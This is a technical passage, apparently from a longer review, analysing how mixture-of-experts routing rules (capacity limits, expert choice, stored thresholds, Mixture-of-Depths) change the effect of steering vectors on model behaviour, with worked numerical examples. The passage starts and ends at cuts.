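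Adding 8 to the target expert's logit, as Athmaram and colleagues do, gives a weight of 0.97 in the toy router and would put the steered token ahead of almost any unsteered one. This makes the intervention reliable for the steered token, but it displaces neighbouring tokens from the expert. A researcher who examined only the steered prompts would see a stable effect and miss the displacement.

That advantage disappears if every token in the batch receives the same bias. Adding a constant to the target expert's logit multiplies that expert's odds by the same factor for every token, so the tokens' ranking by weight for that expert doesn't change. When the expert is full, it keeps the tokens that had the highest weights for it before steering, so the intervention fails on the tokens whose routing it would have changed most.

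### Substitute experts on the same device

In Expanded Drop, each token first selects its top k experts as usual, then also becomes a candidate at every expert on its own device. Each expert keeps the candidates with the highest gate weights until it is full, so a token can end up with more than k experts. He and colleagues tested a version that limited each token to k experts, but left it out because accuracy was slightly lower.

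A steered token that loses its target expert may therefore get a substitute, and the available substitutes depend on how the operator has distributed the experts across processors. In the tests with eight processors, OLMoE had eight experts on each, while Mixtral had one or two. Moving the same model to different hardware could change the substitutes even if the prompt, the steering and the other tokens in the batch stayed the same.

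A steered token that keeps its target expert may also be sent to experts that nobody intended it to use. When steering suppresses an expert, that expert drops out of the token's top k but remains a candidate if it is on the token's device. It also receives fewer requests, so it is more likely to have room and may process the token after all. The suppression would then be incomplete, though the expert's gate weight would be small and the effect on the output probably slight.

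He et al. state that the extra candidates don't change which tokens are assigned to experts that top-k routing has already overfilled. Their pseudo-code doesn't guarantee this, because it ranks top-k and extra candidates together. Suppose k = 2 and an expert has room for one token. The router ranks that expert second for token A, with a weight of 0.13, and third for token B, with a weight of 0.20. Token B gets the place even though the expert isn't in its top two. Steering token B could therefore displace token A even if it left token B's top two experts unchanged.

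A limit can also apply to the total load of each device instead of each expert. For Qwen3-MoE, average accuracy was 75.6% without a limit, 73.9% with an expert limit at C = 1.5 and 74.8% with a device limit at C = 1.0. The two kinds of limit could differ far more in their effect on steering than in average accuracy. With 128 experts, k = 8 and eight devices, suppose that every token requests the same target expert. An expert limit at C = 1.5 admits 9.4% of those requests. A device limit at C = 1.0 has room for all of them, but any requests for the other 15 experts on that device would compete for the same places.

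### Why average accuracy is a poor guide to steering

Studies that add capacity limits to trained models often report small average losses. *Capacity-Aware Inference* reports a loss of 1.2 points for OLMoE-Instruct when Token Drop removed about 12% of assignments. *Efficient Mixture-of-Experts LLM Inference with Apple Silicon NPUs* (2026) reports a loss of about 1% with 10–20% of tokens dropped. These small average losses do not rule out a large effect on steering.

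Changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that a compressed model, which stores its weights with fewer bits or leaves some out, could match the original's accuracy while many individual answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured this across 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original. The share of answers that changed in either direction was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

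Compression and capacity limits are different interventions, so the factor of five may not carry over. With capacity limits too, however, a net loss of 1.2 points can mean that 1.2% of answers became wrong and none became right, or that 10.2% became wrong and 9.0% became right. He and colleagues report only accuracies, so their results do not show which of these happened. They also do not give a batch size for the accuracy tests, although batch size helps determine which tokens compete.

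Benchmark averages can also hide a large loss on one kind of question. He and colleagues tested MolmoE, a version of OLMoE that also accepts images, on SEED-Bench, a set of questions about images. They dropped image tokens before the question's text tokens. At C = 1.0, overall accuracy fell only from 68.7% to 68.0%, but accuracy on questions about text in the image fell from 72.6% to 61.9%. With Expanded Drop, accuracy on those questions was 70.2%.

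The share of dropped assignments is an equally weak guide. Suppose a researcher steers 2% of the tokens in a batch towards one expert, in a model with k = 8. The steered tokens' assignments to that expert make up only 0.25% of all assignments, so the overall drop rate could be 12% whether the expert accepts all of the steered tokens or none of them. Because steering concentrates assignments on one expert, that expert is more likely to accept none of them than the overall rate suggests.

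The size of each lost contribution matters too. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026), a theoretical study of how errors at expert layers affect a model's output, treats the error from dropping an expert as equal to the size of the output it would have contributed. When He and colleagues skipped the 10% of experts with the lightest load in OLMoE-Instruct, they removed only 2% of assignments but lowered average accuracy by 3.0 points, more than twice the loss from dropping 12% at the busiest experts.

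The two studies tested Mixtral at almost the same capacity. At C = 1.5, He and colleagues found that Token Drop lowered the Instruct version's average accuracy by half a point. At C = 1.6, Hayes and colleagues found neighbours that changed the answer to a simple arithmetic prompt. The tests aren't directly comparable, because He and colleagues used an instruction-trained version and did not select neighbours to cause errors. The results don't conflict, though, since a limit can change one answer while having little effect on most others.

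Even if a capacity limit left the average effect of steering unchanged, it could change which samples respond. If steering succeeds on 60 of 100 prompts with one set of neighbours in the batch and on 60 with another, as few as 20 prompts may have responded both times. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering vectors moved the average in the intended direction even though 29–43% of individual samples moved the opposite way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives a range of 3% to 50% for individual datasets.

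## Experts that choose their tokens

Under token choice, a capacity limit makes busy experts drop tokens while other experts still have room. *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing* (Zhou, Lei and colleagues, 2022) reports that this overflow reached 20–40% at some experts. Its method prevents overflow by having each expert choose a fixed number of tokens from the batch, rather than letting tokens choose experts. All experts then carry the same load without an extra term in the training objective. A model trained this way matched the prediction quality of GShard's routing in less than half the training steps.

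Published studies of expert choice mainly report training speed and accuracy. The effects on steering described here are derivations from the selection rule.

### Selection down each column

As in token choice, the router produces a table of scores with one row per token and one column per expert, here after a softmax across the experts. Token choice takes the highest scores in each row. Expert choice takes the highest scores in each column, up to

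capacity = c × n / E

where n is the number of tokens in the batch, E is the number of experts and c is the average number of experts per token. (Zhou and colleagues call c the capacity factor, but it corresponds to k × C in the formula for token choice.) They mostly used c = 2, which costs about as much computation as GShard's two experts per token.

With six tokens, three experts and c = 1, each expert has two places. For one invented set of scores, the two rules give these results:

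| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Token choice, k = 1 | Expert choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | expert 1 | expert 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | expert 2 | expert 2 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 | expert 2 | expert 1 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 | expert 2 | experts 2 and 3 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.23 | expert 2 | none |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.65 | expert 3 | expert 3 |

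Under token choice, expert 2 gets four tokens and the others get one each, while under expert choice every expert gets two. Token 5 has a fairly high score for expert 2, but two other tokens score higher, so it gets no expert. Token 3 goes to expert 1, although its highest score is for expert 2.

In a model with 64 experts and c = 2, Zhou and colleagues found that most tokens had one or two experts, 23% had three or four, and about 3% had more than four. Limiting every token to two experts lowered average accuracy on 11 language tasks from 84.0% to 83.2%, while a limit of three made no difference. The number of experts per token can be much more uneven. Sun, Liu and colleagues trained a model whose experts chose from about 2,000 tokens at a time, and the first token of a text had about ten experts on average, compared with one across all tokens.

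Under token choice, k is fixed, so when steering brings an expert into a token's top k, another expert drops out. Under expert choice, a token that gains an expert may keep all those it had before, so a change in its output could come from that particular expert or from the extra computation.

### A cut-off that depends on the batch

A steered token gets a place only if its new score beats the scores of enough other tokens. Suppose an expert has two places, and the target token scores 0.9 for it. Steering adds 0.5 to the score, raising it to 1.4.

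In one batch, the other tokens score 2.0, 1.6, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The target would have to score above the second-highest of these, 1.6, and its score is too low, so the expert doesn't select it. In another batch, the other tokens score 2.0, 1.2, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1. The target only has to score above 1.2, which it does, so the expert selects it instead of the token that scores 1.2.

The two batches differ by a single token, which scores 1.6 in the first and 1.0 in the second. The steering vector, its strength and the steered token are the same. To succeed, steering would have to add more than 0.7 in the first batch and more than 0.3 in the second.

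In general, let s be the target's score, δ the shift from steering, m the number of places, and θ the m-th highest score among the other tokens. Ignoring ties, the expert accepts the target if

s + δ > θ

Steering therefore makes the expert choose the token only when the cut-off θ lies between the token's old score s and its new one. If s was already above θ, the expert would have chosen the token without steering. Over many random batches, the success rate is the share of batches whose cut-off falls in that interval. A curve of success against steering strength would then depend on the other tokens in the batch as much as on the steered prompt.

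The cut-off varies less in large batches. Sun, Liu and colleagues note that its standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of tokens the expert chooses from. If the scores for an expert are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the expert takes one token in 16, the standard deviation of the cut-off is roughly 0.25 with 64 tokens, 0.04 with 2,048 and 0.003 with 524,288. Steering that lifts a token's score to 0.1 above the average cut-off would then fail in about a third of batches of 64 tokens and about 1% of batches of 2,048. Real cut-offs probably vary more than this, because tokens from the same text tend to resemble each other.

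Under expert choice, every expert fills all its places, so when steering adds a token to an expert's selection, another token loses its place. Puigcerver and colleagues describe such losses as a transfer of computation from an "unlucky" token to a "lucky" one. Likewise, steering a token away from an expert always gives its place to the token with the next-highest score for that expert. Under token choice with a capacity limit, by contrast, a steered token can take an empty place without displacing another token.

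When one token displaces another from an expert, the two can come from different users' texts. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that this dependence can let information pass between users whose inputs share a batch.

### Steering part of a batch

Because each expert has a fixed number of places, the effect of steering rises and then falls as a researcher steers more tokens. In the earlier batch of 1,024 tokens with 8 experts, setting c = 1 gives each expert 128 places. Suppose the steered tokens are a random sample of the batch, and steering adds the same constant to their scores for one expert, large enough to lift them above those of all the unsteered tokens.

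| Tokens steered | Steered tokens with a place | Steered tokens that gained one | Unsteered tokens evicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 37 | about 32 | about 32 |
| 128 | 128 | about 112 | about 112 |
| 256 | 128 | about 96 | about 96 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 0 | 0 |

The third column leaves out the eighth of any random sample that would have a place even without steering. The effect is largest when the number of steered tokens equals the number of places. When there are more steered tokens than places, the expert keeps those that scored highest before steering. When the whole batch is steered, the expert has the same tokens as it would without steering.

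A researcher who switches from steering only the last token of each prompt to steering every token might therefore see the effect on routing disappear. Under token choice with a capacity limit, the number of steered tokens that the target expert processes instead levels off at its capacity.

### Steering every token alike

The last row of the table follows from a short derivation. Suppose a vector v enters directly at the router's input for every token in the batch. For token t, the logit of expert e changes from r(t, e) to r(t, e) + w_e·v. The shift w_e·v depends on the expert but not on the token. For any two tokens t and u, the difference between their logits for that expert is therefore the same as before:

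(r(t, e) + w_e·v) − (r(u, e) + w_e·v) = r(t, e) − r(u, e)

The order of the tokens in each column does not change, so every expert in that layer picks the same tokens as before, however strong the vector is. The same is true if a sigmoid turns each logit into a score, because a sigmoid preserves order. This applies, for example, to the model of Sun, Liu and colleagues, in which experts select tokens by their raw logits and a sigmoid gives the weights.

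Steering every token by 0.5 would fail in the batch where steering the target alone succeeded. The target would still rise to 1.4, but the token at 1.2 would rise to 1.7 and keep its place.

Token choice behaves differently because it compares the experts for one token, and v shifts those experts' logits by different amounts. In the toy router, v = (−0.5, 1) moved a token from experts 1 and 4 to experts 2 and 4, and a strong enough vector in that direction would send every token in the batch to expert 2. The two routing schemes also differ when the logits are changed directly. Adding 8 to one expert's logit for every token, as Athmaram and colleagues' method does at the positions it steers, sends nearly all tokens to that expert under dropless token choice but moves none under expert choice with raw or sigmoid scores.

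Steering all tokens alike doesn't change which tokens each expert chooses, but it can still change the layer's output by changing how strongly each expert acts on those tokens. For example, a token with a logit of 1.2 has a sigmoid weight of 0.77. Adding 0.5 to the logit raises the weight to 0.85, and adding 8 would raise it to almost 1. Hidden-state steering also changes the input that each expert receives.

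Suppression has the same problem. Under token choice, lowering an expert's score far enough for every token leaves it with no tokens, but under expert choice the expert still fills all its places, so suppression can act only through the weights. Subtracting 8 from a logit of 1.2 reduces the sigmoid weight from 0.77 to about 0.001, which nearly eliminates the expert's contribution to that token. However, the token doesn't get another expert in its place, whereas under token choice it would.

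Steering methods designed for token choice can also have unintended results. Fayyaz and colleagues' method raises an expert's score to just above the token's highest score. This adds a different amount for each token, so the derivation doesn't apply. Suppose a researcher promotes expert 3 for all six tokens in the table, and the experts rank tokens by these new scores without another softmax. Expert 3 would take tokens 2 and 1 because their top scores were the largest, even though they had the lowest scores for expert 3 before steering.

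### When the order changes after all

The derivation holds only if the shift in each column is the same for every token, and a softmax across experts can violate this condition. With a softmax, a token's score for one expert depends on its logits for all the others. The softmax cancels the shift if v changes every expert's logit by the same amount, but otherwise the order of tokens within a column can change. This exception applies to the original method, since Zhou and colleagues used a softmax.

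Suppose two tokens have weights of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.25, 0.65) for three experts, and each expert can take only one token. Expert 2 takes the first token because its weight is higher (0.3 against 0.25). A researcher then adds 1 to expert 1's logit for both tokens. The first token's weight for expert 2 falls to 0.15, because expert 1 already had most of that token's weight, while the second token's weight for expert 2 falls only to 0.21. Expert 2 therefore switches to the second token, while expert 1, whose logits were raised, keeps the first.

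As with the Score rule for dropping tokens, adding a constant to a single expert's logit never changes the order of tokens at that expert, only at the others. Adding a vector to the hidden state usually shifts each expert's logit by a different amount, so it can change the order at any expert, including the one the researcher wants to promote.

In *Routers in Vision Mixture of Experts*, Liu, Blondel and colleagues (2024) tested a version of expert choice that avoids this exception. Instead of a softmax alone, it uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, which rescales rows and columns in turn until each row sums to 1 and all columns have the same sum. Rescaling a column cancels any constant that steering adds to it, even when the constants differ between experts, so the final scores and the selection are the same as without steering. However, they weighted the experts' outputs with the ordinary softmax,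 so steering would still change those weights. Steering a single token is also less predictable with this version, because the rescaling can change the scores of all the other tokens.

Normalisation before the router is another exception, since it makes the shift smaller for tokens with large hidden states. In the toy router, two tokens with states (2, 1) and (4, 2.2) have logits for expert 2 of 0.63 and 0.68 after RMSNorm with all learned constants equal to 1. If expert 2 has one place, it takes the second token. Adding v = (−0.5, 1) to both states before normalisation raises the logits to 1.13 and 0.95, so the expert takes the first token instead.

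Because of normalisation, even vectors that are orthogonal to every router row can affect routing. Suppose a researcher steers one token with such a vector, and normalising the larger state shrinks its logits by a fifth. A logit of 1.26 falls to 1.01, so the token loses its place at an expert with a cut-off of 1.1. A logit of −1.26 rises to −1.01, so the token gains a place at an expert with a cut-off of −1.1. Steering could therefore replace a well-matched expert with a poorly matched one. A cut-off can be negative when few tokens have high logits for an expert, because the expert still has to fill its places.

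The derivation also covers only the layer where the vector is added. Even if every expert there selects the same tokens as before, the tokens' states change by different amounts, so their ranking can change at the next router. In a model with raw or sigmoid scores, steering the whole batch alike can therefore still change routing, but only from the next router onward.

### Tokens that no expert picks

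Expert choice can leave many tokens without an expert. Puigcerver and colleagues tested it with c = 1, which gives the experts just enough places in total for one per token. With 16 to 32 experts, about 15% of tokens had no expert, as with token choice. With 100 to 1,000 experts, the share rose above 40–50% in some layers because most experts selected the same tokens.

If experts picked tokens at random, about 36% of tokens would get no expert in a model with 16 experts, and about 37% in a model with 1,000. The 15% rate is well below chance, so experts in the smaller models mostly divided the tokens between them. A rate above 40–50% is higher than chance, which supports the explanation that the experts' choices overlap. Expert choice still outperformed token choice in these tests, even where it dropped more tokens.

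These rates come from image models, and c = 2 would leave fewer tokens out. But they suggest that steered tokens can start with very different numbers of experts. Steering may give a token that no expert picked its first expert at that layer, which could change the token's state a great deal. One more expert may matter little to a token that many experts picked, because it already gets so much computation. The same vector could then seem strong on some tokens and weak on others, even if it led the same expert to pick each of them.

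### Selection over tokens that don't exist yet

When a model processes a whole text in one pass, as in training, expert choice compares each token with later tokens as well as earlier ones. Most language models generate text from left to right, so the later tokens don't exist yet when the model routes the current one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that their method might therefore not immediately apply to this kind of generation.

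The comparison can also give away the answer during training. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and if that token affects which experts process the current one, the routing carries a hint. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, derived how much information this could be. If each token has K experts on average, and R is the share of all experts that this represents, one layer can leak more than

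K × log₂((1 − R) / R) bits per token

For a model with nine such layers, 16 experts and K = 2, this comes to about 50 bits. Identifying one token in the vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits. The hint could therefore be large enough to reveal the next token completely, although a trained model may not use all the information that routing could carry.

Because experts compare tokens with one another, steering one token can affect earlier tokens in the same text, as it can under a capacity limit. For example, steering the last token of a prompt may displace an earlier token from an expert. At later layers, attention carries that change to every token after the displaced one, including the steered token. A researcher might mistake a change before the steered position for a bug.

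During decoding, a new token would compete only with tokens from other conversations. With 32 conversations, 64 experts and c = 2, each expert has one place, so a steered token would reach the target expert only if its score for that expert were the highest of the 32. With a single conversation, the formula gives 0.03 places per expert, which again leaves the token with no expert if the program rounds down. If the program sets a minimum of one place, all 64 experts process the token, and steering cannot change the selection.

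A server could avoid this by processing the whole text again for each new token, but each new token could take earlier tokens' places with an expert and change their internal states. The server could then no longer store and reuse those states, which makes ordinary decoding fast.

Zhou and colleagues suggested collecting a large batch of texts and putting each token of a text in a different group, so that an expert never compares two tokens from the same text. The expert's choice would no longer depend on later tokens in the same text, but every comparison would be with tokens from other texts. Sun, Liu and colleagues instead compare each score with a threshold learned in training.

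### Which models use expert choice

A researcher who steers a well-known open language model is very unlikely to encounter expert choice. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) write in *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* that left-to-right language models "universally adopt" token choice, and their examples include Mixtral, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. "Universally" is a slight overstatement, because Sun, Liu and colleagues trained left-to-right models with expert choice for comparison, but those were small research models that used thresholds during evaluation.

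Expert-choice routing suits diffusion language models better than left-to-right ones. Diffusion models start with every position masked and fill the positions in over a series of steps. Each step processes the whole text at once, with attention in both directions, so every position is available when the experts choose their tokens. Even so, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues report that existing mixture-of-experts diffusion models adopted token-choice routing from left-to-right models.

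Researchers trained diffusion language models with expert choice from scratch, some with 8 billion parameters, and also converted LLaDA-MoE, an existing model that uses token choice. The conversion kept the router's weights but let each expert pick its highest-scoring tokens instead of letting each token pick its highest-scoring experts. This alone lowered the share of HumanEval programming problems solved from 42% to 38%, which shows that the selection rule can change a model's answers even when every weight stays the same. After fine-tuning, the converted model solved 55.5%, compared with 53.9% for the original model with the same fine-tuning, and it generated answers 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

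In some of their models, the number of places also changes from step to step. The 8-billion-parameter version gives each token an average of 2 experts when the whole text is masked, rising towards 14 as the text fills in. An expert has about four times as many places when 10% of the text is masked as when 90% is. The same steered score could therefore be too low to get a token a place early in generation but high enough later. A researcher comparing steering at early and late steps might attribute the difference to the content of the text when the number of places caused it.

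In these models, other requests can change the effect of steering only if their tokens compete with those of the steered text. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues explain that the experts select from the tokens available in the forward pass. If the pass contains a single text, steering one token can still displace another token of that text from an expert, but no other request can change the result. If a server pools several texts, the cut-off for selection depends on all of them.

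Some image generators pool their inputs in this way. *EC-DIT* (Sun, Lei and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of diffusion models from Apple, with up to 97 billion parameters, in which experts choose among patches of a picture. Detailed areas may get several experts and a plain background none. When generating pictures, the models route tokens in groups of 512, which hold two images.

In the largest model, with 64 experts and c = 2, each expert has 16 places for the two images together. If a researcher steered one image strongly towards an expert, that image's patches could take all 16 places, leaving none for the other image. The amount of detail in the second image could also determine whether steering works on the first.

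## Fixed thresholds in place of comparison within the batch

Under expert choice, the rest of the batch affects a token's selection at an expert only by setting the cut-off. Expert Threshold routing, which Sun and colleagues published in March 2026, stores one cut-off per expert and applies it in every batch. Each expert accepts exactly the tokens whose logits are above its stored cut-off. Several earlier systems train a small network to predict which tokens would have been selected by comparison within the batch.

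### A moving average of past cut-offs

For each training batch of N tokens, with each expert taking one token in E on average, the program does the following:

1. Expert i accepts every token whose logit is above its stored cut-off c_i.
2. The program finds the cut-off that expert choice would have used, which is the k-th highest logit for that expert in the batch, with k = N/E.
3. It moves the stored cut-off slightly towards that value:

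c_i ← β × c_i + (1 − β) × (k-th highest logit), with β = 0.999

If the stored cut-off is 1.2 and the current batch's cut-off is 1.6, the new stored value is 1.2004. This update comes after the selection, so selection never compares a token's score with others from its own batch, even in training. The average covers roughly the last 1,000 batches, or about 500 million tokens in the main experiment. After training, the cut-offs stay fixed.

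Such a slow average lags when the logits change quickly, as they do early in training. This left many experts with too few tokens, so Sun and colleagues used ordinary expert choice for the first 4,000 of about 19,000 steps.

They also prove a limit on the leak under expert choice, which Wang and colleagues had put at about 50 bits per token. Given the cut-off, a token's own logit determines whether the expert selects it, so later tokens can pass no more information into the selection than the cut-off contains. If each cut-off takes 16 bits, a model with nine such layers and 16 experts per layer has 2,304 bits of cut-offs, or about 1.1 bits per token over a pool of 2,048 tokens. Reaching 50 bits per token would require cut-offs of unlimited precision.

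### How far the cut-off moves between batches

Under expert choice, the cut-off varies between pools because each pool is a different sample of tokens. Its standard deviation is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of tokens in the pool. Suppose an expert takes one token in 16 and the tokens are independent. In a pool of 2,048 tokens, an average of 128 score above the long-run cut-off, with a standard deviation of about 11. The expert must take exactly 128, so the cut-off rises or falls until the count is right. In a pool of 524,288 tokens, the average is 32,768 and the standard deviation is about 175. Relative to the average, this variation is 16 times smaller, so the cut-off moves 16 times less.

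If the scores also follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an expert would reject a token that scores slightly above the average cut-off this often:

| Token's lead over the average cut-off | Rejected, pool of 2,048 | Rejected, pool of 524,288 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 45% | 3% |
| 0.02 | 32% | practically never |
| 0.05 | 13% | practically never |

Most tokens are further from the boundary. Averaged over all tokens, an expert's decision about a token would differ between two random batches about 0.6% of the time with the smaller pool and 0.04% with the larger. With 16 experts, that is roughly one changed decision per layer for every 10 tokens with the smaller pool and for every 170 with the larger.

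The logits that Sun and colleagues plotted were roughly bell-shaped with a heavier right tail, so the exact percentages would differ in their model. The factor of 16 depends less on the shape of the distribution than on the tokens being independent, which is doubtful in small pools. Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts*, measured how uneven the load was in a model with 256 experts. In the worst layer, the busiest expert had 1.74 times an even share over a whole training step, but 6.38 times within the small groups of tokens that processors handled together. Both chance and similarity between tokens from the same text make the load less even in small groups.

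### Results without steering

Sun and colleagues trained models with 575 million parameters, of which about 195 million process each token, on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Each mixture-of-experts layer has a shared expert and 16 other experts, of which a token uses one on average. CORE is a collection of language tasks on which random guessing scores about zero.

| Training rule | Tokens compared | Validation loss (lower is better) | CORE (higher is better) |
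|---|---|---|---|
| Expert choice | 2k | 2.910 | 17.91 |
| Expert choice | 8k | 2.845 | 18.83 |
| Expert choice | 64k | 2.841 | 18.75 |
| Expert choice | 512k | 2.843 | 19.94 |
| Expert Threshold | none, after the first 4,000 steps | 2.844 | 19.88 |

All five models used stored thresholds during evaluation, including those trained with expert choice. The table therefore compares training rules and can't show how well a model would perform if it still compared tokens within the batch during evaluation. None of the tests involved steering.

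The threshold rule matched expert choice with large pools, and both beat token choice, whose validation loss was between 2.892 and 2.898. The CORE scores are less reliable for ranking the methods. A version of Expert Threshold without the 4,000 initial steps had the same validation loss of 2.844 but a CORE score of only 16.87, so the difference between 19.94 and 19.88 means little.

The model trained with 2k-token pools had a loss of 2.874 in training and 2.910 in evaluation. With 512k-token pools, the losses were 2.840 and 2.843. Sun and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the noisy cut-offs of small pools, which match the stored average poorly. Each text in this experiment had 2,048 tokens, so a small pool held about one text, and another possible cause is that the model learned to use information about later tokens from the routing. That information is lost when fixed thresholds replace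 comparison within the pool.

The gap almost disappeared at 8k tokens, where the losses were 2.844 and 2.845. Changing the rule can therefore have almost no effect on average loss, at least for unsteered text.

### Steering against a stored cut-off

In the earlier expert-choice example, steering raised a token's score from 0.9 to 1.4, which was enough in one batch but not in the other. With a stored cut-off of 1.3, steering would succeed in both batches, and with 1.5 it would fail in both. A researcher could calculate the necessary shift beforehand by subtracting the token's score from the cut-off.

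The steered token also doesn't displace other tokens, because the expert has no fixed capacity. Steering one request therefore can't affect another except through rounding, just as under dropless token choice.

Steering every token has a very different effect from the one it has under expert choice, where an equal shift in one expert's logits leaves its selection unchanged. A stored cut-off doesn't rise with the scores, so the expert's load grows. For normally distributed logits with a standard deviation of 1, and an expert that normally takes one token in 16, the shares are:

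| Shift added to every token's logit | Share accepted, expert choice | Share accepted, stored cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.25% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| +0.5 | 6.25% | 15% |
| +1 | 6.25% | 30% |
| +8 | 6.25% | nearly 100% |

Suppression therefore works again, because lowering an expert's logits far enough leaves it with no tokens.

Steering also changes the amount of computation. Suppose a steering vector raises the logits of 8 experts by 1 and lowers those of the other 8 by 1. The average shift is zero, but the average number of experts per token rises from 1 to about 2.4, because the raised experts gain far more tokens than the lowered ones lose. Any change in the model's behaviour could then be due to the extra computation, and a random vector with shifts of the same size might produce a similar change.

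Even a vector orthogonal to every router row can alter the load if the model normalises the hidden state before routing. If the normalisation shrank all logits by a fifth, expert choice would still select the same tokens, since their order would not change, but the share above a stored cut-off would fall from 6.25% to 2.8%.

These differences matter for a model that is trained with expert choice and run with thresholds, as four of the five in the results table are. Suppose a researcher tests a vector on such a model with the training code, adding it to every token at the router's input, and finds no change in that layer's routing. With the inference code, the same weights, prompts and vector could send almost five times as many tokens to one expert. The small gap between training and evaluation loss doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the two rules agree closely on the ordinary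 distribution of logits, and steering moves the logits away from that distribution.

A researcher could also leave the program in training mode by mistake, so that the stored cut-offs continue to update. If every token receives the same shift, the cut-offs would move towards the steered scores by about 10% of the shift after 100 batches and half of it after about 700. The steering would seem to wear off, and the changed cut-offs would also apply to unsteered prompts run afterwards.

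### The cap in training

Because a threshold doesn't fix how many tokens each expert receives, a batch with many high scores could exhaust a processor's memory. Sun and colleagues therefore limited each expert during training to between 50% and 150% of an even share of the tokens. They dropped tokens above the upper limit and padded the batch if an expert fell below the lower one. They removed both limits at inference.

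After the first 4,000 steps, experts accepted about 6.5% of tokens on average, against a target of 6.25%, and the limits rarely applied. But with the normal distribution used above, steering that added only 0.22 to every token's logit for an expert would bring that expert to its upper limit. A shift of 1 would make 30% of tokens eligible, but the upper limit would admit only 9.4% of the batch, so about two-thirds of the eligible tokens would lose the expert. Which ones lost it would again depend on the other tokens.

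An operator short of memory might want a similar cap at inference, and it would often take effect in a small batch. In a decoding batch of 32 tokens, an expert would receive two on average and could take at most three. Even without steering, a given expert would by chance be assigned more than three tokens about 14% of the time.

### Predicting the result of the comparison

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, faced the same problem in a model where tokens can skip whole blocks. Every second block, consisting of attention and a feed-forward network, processes only the highest-scoring tokens in each text. In the best version, these blocks processed 256 of 2,048 tokens and the rest skipped them. Tokens are compared only within their own text, so other requests in the batch don't matter. But the comparison includes later tokens, which don't exist yet during generation,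 so generation needs another rule.

Raposo and colleagues tried two remedies. The first adds a term to the training objective that pushes the router's sigmoid output above 0.5 for selected tokens and below 0.5 for the others, so 0.5 can serve as a fixed threshold. This worsened the main training objective by 0.2–0.3%. The second trains a small separate network to predict from a token's hidden state whether it would have been selected. This does not affect the main objective.

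They report accuracies of 97% to 99% for this prediction and little loss of quality during generation. A predictor that rejected every token would already be right 87.5% of the time, so these accuracies are less impressive than they sound. At 97% accuracy, with errors split evenly between wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected tokens, the predictor would miss 12% of the tokens that the block should process.

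Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *MoMa*, had less success when they added Mixture-of-Depths to an expert-choice model for text and images. They trained the predictors after the main model, using selections made over a whole batch. The combination saved computation in pre-training but did worse than the model without Mixture-of-Depths when generating from left to right. They attribute the worse performance to the combination's sensitivity to routing errors.

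Steering affects the two remedies differently. With a fixed threshold on the router's own output, raising the router logit makes the block more likely to accept the token. With a separate predictor, the main router only determines the weight of the block's output, as in the model of Lin and colleagues. Steering the router logits would then change the weights but not the selection. Steering the hidden state would affect both the router and the predictor, but not necessarily in the same way, because the predictor learned from unsteered states. A steering vector could raise a token's router score while lowering its predicted chance of selection.

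A changed selection in Mixture-of-Depths also affects later tokens in the text, because they can't attend to a token in a block it skips. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses similar selection in a model that applies the same layers repeatedly, and only tokens accepted for one pass can compete for the next. If steering causes a token to miss the second pass, it therefore can't enter the third either.

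Image generators can use predictors too. *DiffMoE* (2025) pools patches across the batch only during training. At inference, it uses a small network to select which patches each expert processes.

### Stored biases in token-choice models

Some token-choice models also store a number for each expert, but they use it to compare experts rather than to accept or reject tokens. Quantile Balancing, a method that Neitemeier and colleagues study, adds a bias to each expert's logit before selecting the top k. It calculates the bias from the scores of all tokens in one training step and applies it in the next, so that a token needs a higher logit to select a busy expert. The biases affect only the selection, and each chosen expert's weight comes from its original logit. Neitemeier and colleagues attribute an approximate version of the method to the developers of Kimi K3, an open model from 2026.

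The biases stop changing when training ends, so after that they don't make routing depend on the batch, but they can still cause a steering method that ignores them to fail. In the toy router, with logits of 2, 1, −2 and 1.5, suppose the stored biases are 0.3, 0.2, −0.9 and 0.4. A researcher promotes expert 3 by setting its logit to 2.01, just above the highest. Adding the biases gives scores of 2.3, 1.2, 1.11 and 1.9, so expert 3 comes last and the token still goes to experts 1 and 4, whatever else is in the batch.

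## Serving methods that share experts across a batch

In a model that uses token choice without a capacity limit, other requests affect a token's routing only through rounding differences. Several serving methods from 2025 and 2026 change this without retraining the model. They limit how many different experts a batch uses, so a token's experts depend partly on the other tokens' routing.

The papers introducing these methods report speed and accuracy, but no tests on steered models. Unless a measurement is given, the effects on steering described here are derived from the published rules.

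### Why a larger batch slows decoding

A graphics processor stores the model's weights in its main memory. Before an expert can process a token, the processor has to copy that expert's weights into a small, fast memory on the chip. During decoding, each expert receives only a few tokens, so the copying takes much longer than the calculation. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, model the time for one layer as

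time = b × T + a × B × k

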